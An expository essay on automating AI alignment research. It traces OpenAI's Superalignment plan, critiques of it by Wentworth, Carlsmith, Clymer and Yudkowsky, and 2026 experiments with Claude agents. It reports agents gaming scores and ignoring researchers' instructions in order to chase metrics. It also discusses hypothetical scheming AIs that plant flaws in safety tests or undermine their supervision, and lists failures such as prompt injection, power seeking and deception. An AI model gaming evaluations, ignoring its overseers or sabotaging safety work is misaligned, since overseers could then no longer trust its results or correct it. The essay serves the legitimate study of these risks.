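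That is a real improvement, though it gives little information about the flaws that everyone missed. Reviewers who had been finding four of every ten flaws, for example, would now find six and still miss four. The method also shares a weakness with approval-based amplification, because training rewards whatever convinces the assisted reviewer.

OpenAI nevertheless believed that evaluating alignment research was "substantially easier than producing it", especially with such help. Its researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing it, until AI systems did nearly all of the intellectual work. OpenAI also justified using language models by saying that they don't pursue goals of their own before further training, though this reason gets weaker as developers add reinforcement learning.

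OpenAI acknowledged in the statement that an AI assistant's subtle biases might grow as people relied on it to judge other systems. It also acknowledged that even the least capable model that could help with alignment might be too dangerous to use if it wasn't already aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

Leike defended the plan in a December 2022 post, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* partly reproduces. He thought AI had developed in a favourable direction, because a few years earlier the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would have known very little about human values. But he insisted that developers always bear the burden of proving that a new system is aligned enough, however well the previous one behaved.

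On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company gave itself four years, which would have ended in mid-2027, and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

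The team planned to use AI to help evaluate work that people couldn't judge alone, and to study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervises. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

Deliberate misalignment gives a laboratory something it otherwise lacks, a set of cases where it knows the right answer. Suppose the team trains 20 misaligned models and catches all of them. If its methods missed 14% of such models, it would still get a perfect score about one time in 20:

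$$(1-0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

So a perfect score is possible even with a fairly high failure rate. The score also covers only faults like the ones the team planted. A model that becomes deceptive without anyone intending it may hide its deception in a way that no one thought to include in the test.

OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it had done so. It also noted that future models might learn to detect and undermine their supervision during training. Later that month, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host described the team's task as building a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

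Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work". He said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought people instead had to solve how to align the next generation of models, a substantially easier problem, and that each generation could then help align the one after it.

### The end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

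Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it had received nothing close to the promised 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the total every year, or 5% a year for four years. The sources disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions.

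The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for the human supervisors of a future superintelligence. One of the sources said the lack of computing power held back more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman and Wu had also left by August, so all three people who wrote the 2022 statement were gone.

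These events showed how easily a company can underfund an automated alignment researcher, but did not test whether one could work. OpenAI still wants to automate research, but Fortune (2026) described its target in September 2026 as an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that sets its own questions and runs experiments with less human supervision. Some people hope that such a system would find new ways to align AI. It would also do the research that Leike had expected his alignment researcher to compete with.

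### Two pieces of research to judge

Whether the plan is safe depends largely on how hard it is to judge research, which varies a great deal from one project to another. Suppose an automated researcher proposes a way to make a chatbot more truthful. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with known answers, the share of true answers rises from 70% to 85%. A reviewer can repeat the test in an afternoon, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four points. The reviewer should also write some new questions, in case the chatbot only learned the answers to the old ones. A careful reviewer could do all of this without being able to invent the method.

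Now suppose the same system argues that the chatbot has no hidden failures left. It lists eight ways the chatbot might be secretly dishonest and gives a good reason to rule out each. The reviewer can check all eight reasons and still approve a false conclusion, because there may be a ninth way that isn't on the list. To find it, the reviewer has to think of something the automated researcher missed, which makes judging the research no easier than doing it.

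The difference arises partly because one example is enough to prove that a failure exists, whereas proving that none exists requires ruling out every possibility. AI critics are therefore most useful when they find something. The reviewer can examine the ninth way if a critic describes it, but if the critic finds nothing, the reviewer has to judge how likely the critic was to notice a failure.

Say the argument has a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and the critic would find such a flaw 80% of the time. After the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is

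$$\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7} \approx 0.08$$

If the critic has the same blind spots as the author and would find the flaw only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 28%. Ten more critics of the same kind would hardly lower it. This is a serious problem for a laboratory that uses one model both to write and to review research.

Carlsmith calls tasks like the benchmark "number go up". Most empirical science is harder to judge, because people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. He thinks scientists have a good record of doing this, but that the record is worse in philosophy, in forecasting the distant future and in the conceptual part of alignment, where people often keep disagreeing.

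The argument over Leike's post was mostly about where alignment falls in this range. One commenter said that selecting for proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another answered that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognizing good work is far easier than producing it, even without formal statements to check, and placed alignment somewhere in the middle. The first replied that judging work is easy in those fields because they have precise concepts, which alignment still lacks.

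Someone then tried to put numbers on the danger. Of all possible texts of 10,000 bits, imagine that $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that $2^{100}$ of those are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones is right with probability

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}$$

The commenter guessed that five years of study by a top researcher might cut the number of promising proposals to $2^{150}$, but that the chance of a correct one would still be only $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

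The calculation is weak because nobody picks proposals at random. Another participant objected that it would apply equally to human authors, and would imply that nearly everything people write on the subject is persuasive and wrong. Its defenders answered that people can partly observe their own reasoning, and can trust the process that led them to an idea as well as the idea itself. An AI might instead give a convincing account of reasoning it never did. The numbers therefore matter less than whether the AI is trying to be right or only to appear so.

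Cryptography gave both Leike and his opponents an example. Cryptographers may have spent ten times as much effort learning what makes a cipher secure as they spent designing AES, a standard cipher, and they still can't prove that AES is secure, so the example favours Leike's opponents when nobody has found an attack. It favours Leike when a critic does find one, because a successful attack is easier to recognize than to invent.

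One commenter pointed out that the worry about fooling reviewers applies to systems trained by rewarding approval. A model that only imitates existing alignment research is no more likely to fool its readers than the researchers who wrote it, and might still speed up the field considerably. The commenter accepted that inner alignment would still be a problem. OpenAI's plan gave up this protection for the chance to outperform those researchers.

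*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the AIs doing alignment research aren't trying to sabotage it. It argues that their work will still contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that developers may draw an overconfident conclusion when they combine results, even if each result is correct.

Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if they all depend on the model not realizing it is being tested, they may fail together, and the chance that all five miss it could be close to 20%. In that case, anyone who treats the tests as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred. Reading the five reports separately won't reveal the mistake, because each report is correct.

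### The client who can't judge the expert

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the people delegating alignment research to an AI were a bigger problem than the AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares them to a client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment research also won't know what they need or which requests make sense.

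In Wentworth's own example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow that question on the internet. An engineer inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the engineer's boss decides to trust the answer. Neither notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth thought that perhaps 30% of the people hoping to delegate alignment would spot this particular error, and he expected real errors to be subtler.

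Choosing an expert also takes expertise. The user of a language model has to decide which character to prompt, or which answers to reward in training, and a user who can't tell expert answers from confident but wrong ones will often reward the wrong ones. This problem applies to both Jozdien's simulated alignment researcher and OpenAI's system. Trying again doesn't help if the user never finds out that the last attempt failed.

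Wentworth thought that better interfaces would reduce some of these mistakes, but that their designers would need to know which mistakes to prevent. His main advice to anyone planning to delegate the work was to learn more about alignment, especially of systems much smarter than people. He thought even partial understanding would help.

Some readers objected that his argument would also rule out ordinary delegation, since people often successfully pay others for work they couldn't do themselves. A later reviewer of the post replied more carefully that if checking an idea weren't generally easier than having it, someone who had really solved alignment would be no more able to convince people than someone who hadn't, which the reviewer didn't believe. The reviewer thought that a cautious laboratory could get some value from delegation by moving one step at a time and spending a long time on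 each proposal, but that a reckless one would ask its AI for advice and then follow reckless advice.

I think the reply succeeds for research whose results can be seen later. Someone who hires a plumber without knowing any plumbing soon finds out whether the pipe leaks. But if an argument that no hidden failure remains is wrong, there is no such sign until the failure happens, so Wentworth's objection holds for arguments of that kind.

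### Keeping the human way of thinking

Two proposals from February 2023 were meant to get useful work from AI without giving up human-like thought. In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and Janus suggested that researchers learn to work closely with language models that developers haven't turned into agents. The model generates many continuations of a researcher's text, and the researcher sets the aims, chooses among the continuations and decides where to go next. This partly answers Wentworth's objection, because the researcher, as the client, takes part in every step, but the work can then go no faster than the researcher.

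Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, proposed cognitive emulation. They wanted to build systems that reason as people do, in steps that people can follow, so that the systems would have human abilities and limits for the same reasons that humans have them. Such a system would have to match a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour, which would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that a model may imitate people by alien means. Such a system would be hard to build, because training on text rewards correct predictions however the model arrives at them.

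### Carlsmith's ways to fail

By 2025 the debate had shifted to what such a plan would need to succeed. Carlsmith adopted Leike's term "alignment MVP" and defined it as AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. So if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP, and this approach might work even if they couldn't align one on their own.

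He then lists the ways it could fail. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't capable enough | It runs experiments well but never has a good idea for one |
| The AI schemes | It leaves a flaw in a safety test so that its successor can pass |
| There is too little data | Few papers exist that experts agree are excellent |
| Developers make too little effort | They build training tasks for coding but none for alignment |
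| People judge the work badly | Training rewards papers that agree with the reviewer |
| The AI works, but too late | A rival builds something dangerous six months later |
| Human-level research isn't enough | No amount of it solves the problem |

Superalignment's shortage of chips is one of the practical failures, a category Carlsmith considers extremely serious. He has no clever solution to these failures and says developers have to spend the money, do the tedious work and make the time, if necessary by slowing the development of more powerful AI.

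He focuses mostly on bad judgement, and distinguishes between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it. People do both with human colleagues. A reviewer who can't follow every step of a paper may still know that its author is honest and was trying to get the right answer. Developers have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely.

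Imitation is one possible source of such evidence. Suppose developers train an AI on the work of an excellent researcher, Bob, and it behaves like Bob wherever they can check. They might then trust it to behave like Bob where they can't. Carlsmith says this would be a fast route to an alignment MVP, but he regards it as a very open question whether it would work, because so little of Bob's work exists and nobody can train on Bob's thoughts. He treats resemblance to a person, which was the main reason to trust Christiano's copycat, as a hypothesis that experiments could test.

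He prefers that laboratories first automate empirical research, where people can judge the results. They would then use that automation to run many experiments on AI-assisted evaluation, how models behave in new situations, and tools for reading models' internals. With better ways to check research, they could then automate conceptual research.

This is the most practical answer anyone has given to the problem of the missing ninth item, but it has a gap, which Carlsmith partly acknowledges. Testing an evaluation method requires questions with known answers, and conceptual questions rarely have them. A method that works on physics problems may not work on conceptual questions. He also mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organization Ought, in which splitting coding tasks among several people was less efficient than giving them to one person.

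Scheming makes automated alignment research harder, because an AI trying to mislead people with its work will look for gaps in their checks. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first good automated researchers wouldn't be either. Developers might also give the work to systems with only short-term aims, or learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary last resort, they could use research from a system they didn't trust if they could check the results thoroughly.

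Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have deliberately led physics astray if his colleagues had been watching for it. Einstein could certainly have withheld his best ideas, but convincing physicists of a false theory would have been much harder because they could test its predictions. Conceptual arguments make no such predictions, so Carlsmith is less hopeful about getting them safely from a scheming AI.

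In his account, developers can therefore succeed only if they judge the research well enough, deal with scheming, and invest enough time and resources. He thinks they have a real chance, but that failure on any of the three is worryingly plausible.

### When developers could stop checking

An alignment MVP may still need human supervision. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Josh Clymer asks when developers could do without that supervision and let AI agents replace human safety researchers, which he calls passing the buck. He expects that showing the agents can be trusted with this work will be harder than showing they are capable enough.

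Clymer describes four arguments that developers could combine. The first is that the agents are approximately aligned and will stay that way until they finish the job. The second is that automatic controls, which the agents can't disable, prevent them from causing harm in the meantime. The third is that experience with AI-assisted research suggests that further work under human supervision would add little. The fourth is that the agents have incentives to behave as safely as humans would.

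Only the first of these concerns what the agents are like, while the others concern their surroundings. The comparison with humans sets a standard of safety without requiring the agents to think like humans. The argument about diminishing returns is especially useful because it compares two risks. Developers only have to show that waiting longer would make handing over little safer, not that handing over is safe.

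The hard part is that the job changes as the agents do it. They have to design their successors, who design their own, and people have tested only the first generation. If each generation has a 98% chance of being as trustworthy as the one before, the chance that all of the next 20 are is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The agents can improve these odds only by finding and fixing each other's faults. Part of the discussion of Clymer's post imagines them as simulations of Yudkowsky, or "Eliezer sims". A varied population of sims would probably go wrong in different ways, so each could detect and fix the others' failures. But they might also behave well on six-month tasks and plan to defect once someone asked them to create a successor. The reply was that developers might be able to detect such a thought, which was at least easier than coping with a huge change in the kind of work the agents do.

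### Yudkowsky and Soares on delegated research

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could safely build a simulation of him. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, he says that an actress trained to simulate him successfully would become dangerous, because a mind at that level starts reflecting on itself and "pulling itself together".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would already be too capable to trust with the task. If they are right, Leike's minimal viable product doesn't exist, because every system good enough to help is too dangerous to use. In 2022, OpenAI had listed this possibility among the limitations of its approach.

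Carlsmith collects several of their reasons. Soares thinks certain kinds of research require a mind to keep asking what it is really trying to do and why. People who do this sometimes discover that they care about different things than they had thought, and an AI might too, with no guarantee that people would like the result. Yudkowsky adds that alignment research covers unusually dangerous subjects. To do it well, a system has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, which it would also have to understand in order to escape control.

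Yudkowsky's argument about checking draws on his disagreement with Christiano. He says that people interested in AI safety have failed for ten years to settle which of them is right, although both are human and, he believes, honest. He sees no reason to expect them to do better with the claims of alien minds that may be lying. He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because there people can see the results and verify that they are good.

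Yudkowsky's long disagreement with Christiano is good evidence that people judge conceptual research badly, as Carlsmith also expects, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of research. Yudkowsky's exception for interpretability is also a larger concession than it may seem, because better interpretability is one of the first things Carlsmith would ask an automated researcher for, and he would use it to decide whether to trust the system with harder questions.

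Carlsmith is less worried about the dangerous subjects, since models already read about all of them in ordinary training. He also points out a strong prediction of Soares's view, that AI systems won't do serious science at the level of top humans without starting to scheme.

Other supporters of delegation reply that as AI systems take on research that is harder for people to judge, the systems also put more effort into judging it, so no single step has to be very large. They think a system that people could trust with year-long research tasks would probably be enough to begin. They accept that this doesn't show anyone can build such a system, and think that mostly depends on whether the first human-level AI researchers will scheme.

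## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which copies of its language model, Claude, did alignment research. The copies worked as agents, able to write and run code, train other models, read the results and decide what to try next. Jan Leike, who had planned an automated alignment researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote the first study.

In both studies, people chose problems where a program could score the results, so the studies mostly avoid the dispute over whether people can check research that a program can't score.

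### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model that often gets it wrong. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, as it did in the Superalignment team's 2023 experiments.

The main task was to look at two chatbot replies and pick the better one. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion. The student saw the teacher's answers but never the correct ones. Its score is the share of the performance gap it recovers:

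$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches if it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. To do better, a student has to learn from the teacher what the task is and then use knowledge that the teacher lacks.

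Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in its own isolated environment. They posted findings on a shared forum and could use each other's code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only scores. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the teacher were at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, the humans' method would produce a student at 64.6% and the agents' method one at 79.4%.

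The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, and the two in this study were adjusting known methods. The agents could also submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test data more like practice material. The agents sometimes gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

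### What the agents came up with

One of the agents' methods treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of question, then combines the teacher's answer with the student's own first guess. Suppose the student gives reply A a 0.6 chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on such questions, the chance that A is better falls to

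$$\frac{0.6\times 0.3}{0.6\times 0.3+0.4\times 0.7}\approx 0.39$$

If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.55, so the method still favours A. The student trains on these corrected answers, its guesses improve, and the process repeats. The method scored 0.78.

Another method scored 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples where the teacher's answer fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples internally. Wen and colleagues considered this idea "alien", but found most of the others simple and intuitive. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's view of checking, at least for problems where solutions can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are much harder to verify if developers reward only results.

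The agents made much more progress when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, all nine soon settled on a few similar approaches and reached a little less than three times the humans' score. Performance also fell when Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. The agents rushed into full experiments without first running small tests to see whether an idea could work.

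Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas may make up for a lack of research taste, the intuition that tells an experienced researcher what is worth trying. For example, if 20% of an expert's ideas work, the chance that at least one of five works is 67%. If only 2% of an agent's ideas work, the chance that at least one of 150 does is

$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95$$

As with Leike's million ideas, this helps only if something can pick out the good ones, which a score can do cheaply.

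### Weaker results elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied the two leading methods to new tasks, in which a model judged whether a mathematical answer or code was correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

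The final test, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the unreliable-witness method, which had scored 0.78, not 0.97. They think it failed because the model's first guesses on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They had tried only one simple way of getting those guesses, so a better way might make the method work.

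One failed transfer shows that a high score on small models is poor evidence of success in production, though not that the agents' ideas are useless there. Wen and colleagues say the agents are particularly good at finding tricks that depend on the data and models they work with.

### Ten failures that already have tests

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to what laboratories do before releasing a model. The agents had to train small open models, of roughly two to seven billion parameters, to stop misbehaving, and the study covered ten failures. The paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had a bolder title in an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

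| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Contradicts what it believes when someone pressures it |
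| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success at the expense of the real goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the team's leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before testing it. Another copy of Claude read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Without that rule, the agents could have trained the small models to imitate Claude. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training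 on one GPU.

Three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, if a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is

$$(0.8\times 0.5\times 0.2)^{1/3}\approx 0.43$$

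A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents work against only one of the three benchmarks for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on the second and widened it by 12% on the third, so the vulnerability to prompt injection remained mostly unfixed.

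Some doubt also remains about the main results. Chen and colleagues checked them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model converses with another to elicit bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 1 the best. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the untrained model's score from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, where the best methods closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks, the score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, too few to tell whether further gains on the benchmarks had stopped making the model safer.

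The training also made the models worse at following precise instructions. Their scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their test could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

### Ideas from 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

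Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers had no chance to improve their ideas. They submitted a written plan, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. A human researcher with the same feedback would surely have changed something, especially on the three failures where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

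The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each measured score by about three points, the luckiest would appear about eight points better than it really is. Comparing averages can also mislead. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

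Anthropic takes the results as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from. Over 30 runs, these agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In a further test on jailbreaks, five agents each received a different human idea. Their work was more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, variety had fallen to about 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, the same as if 92% of the methods belonged to one of eight families and 8% to another.

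This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting points helped a lot, but those starting points were vague directions. Wen and colleagues also found that specific ideas prepared in advance made the agents do worse. An agent that can test dozens of ideas may gain little from a detailed plan, even a good one.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Leike had hoped that each generation of models could help align the next. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8. The copy had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of capability.

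In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap as measured with Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

That figure makes the agent's method look better than it is, since production training has to deal with more than ten failures. Anthropic mentions political bias as one the study left out. Sonnet 5 could also measure each attempt with the kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

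Similar experiments on larger open models show how a model can look safer by becoming less useful. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest safety score was 48.0, but that attempt didn't qualify because the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. The best qualifying attempt scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and set up a test for it, but they couldn't have tested for a side effect that nobody had thought of.

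### Two papers that the experts rejected

Most research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, then had the paper's authors review what the agent wrote. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* had proposed a related test, in which agents continue a completed project from its early notes and code.

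Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the characters a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the main August experiments, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing.

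The original authors rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours.

The agent working on characters had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six ways to detect changed data, all of which failed within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion a "huge leap". The failure of six methods doesn't show that every other method would fail.

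Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues note that the evidence does not show that AI can already judge research better than it can do research, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

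They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released the reviews so others can judge.

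The results still contrast sharply with those of the August study, since the same model did well at one kind of research and badly at the other. Part of the difference may come from the standard, because the NeurIPS reviewers wanted an original contribution, while any rise in the score counted as progress for Anthropic's agents. But Anthropic's agents could also tell from the score when an approach had failed and which one to try next, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled those decisions worst.

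### Finding out what the agents did

People may not know what happened in a run even when it has a score. In 2026, another team of alignment researchers ran groups of four to six Claude agents, usually for about 16 hours, and each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. To follow the work, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A second model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intention. One reader objected that an answer to a direct question is weaker evidence than the submissions.

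In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought all the agents had done useful work, but the check-ins showed that some had spent part of the time only trying to raise the score.

In another run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model that later training wouldn't remove. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then invented harder tests for themselves and passed those too. The team considered this by far its most successful run, and the agents did much the same when the team repeated it.

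In the least successful task, agents collected evidence for a blog post, which a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers told the agents to do proper research, but the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to get the highest score. In a repeat, one agent restarted without its earlier conversation and began to gather real data, but it went back to chasing the score after it lost first place. A researcher had dismissed the whole repeat as worthless and missed the useful part.

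Three tasks are not enough to show that agents do better research without a score, especially since the score in the blog post was unreliable. They suggest that a score can rise even when the work is poor, and that a disappointing run can contain good work. The agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the runs went on, so reading everything would hardly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues partly addressed the unclear descriptions by making agents explain each method in a standard format before testing it.

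### How much imitation is left

The agents' ideas were often close to what a human researcher would have suggested. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods in the August study trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, which is also a standard approach. AI judges rated the novelty of the winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, about the same as the human ideas at 36 and 41.

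The best human idea and the best agent idea for reducing deception were nearly the same. The model would correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but might agree that it was Sydney when the question came with pressure or a false claim. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer in the second case as in the first. The human researcher focused on questions where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the claim was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict every claim.

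The published literature probably helped the agents. In one sycophancy comparison without internet access, agents with a survey of earlier work closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without one. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. They also pushed the agents away from familiar ideas by accepting only methods that a judge found surprising, and the novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66. When audited, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

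Many of the agents' methods relied on imitation, usually with the small model imitating itself. About 74% of the methods trained the model on its own answers, so that it learned to always behave as it already did under good conditions. In an experiment on sycophancy, ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. When the agents could also use KL divergence to match the model to a version of itself that gave better answers, the figure rose to 18.7%.

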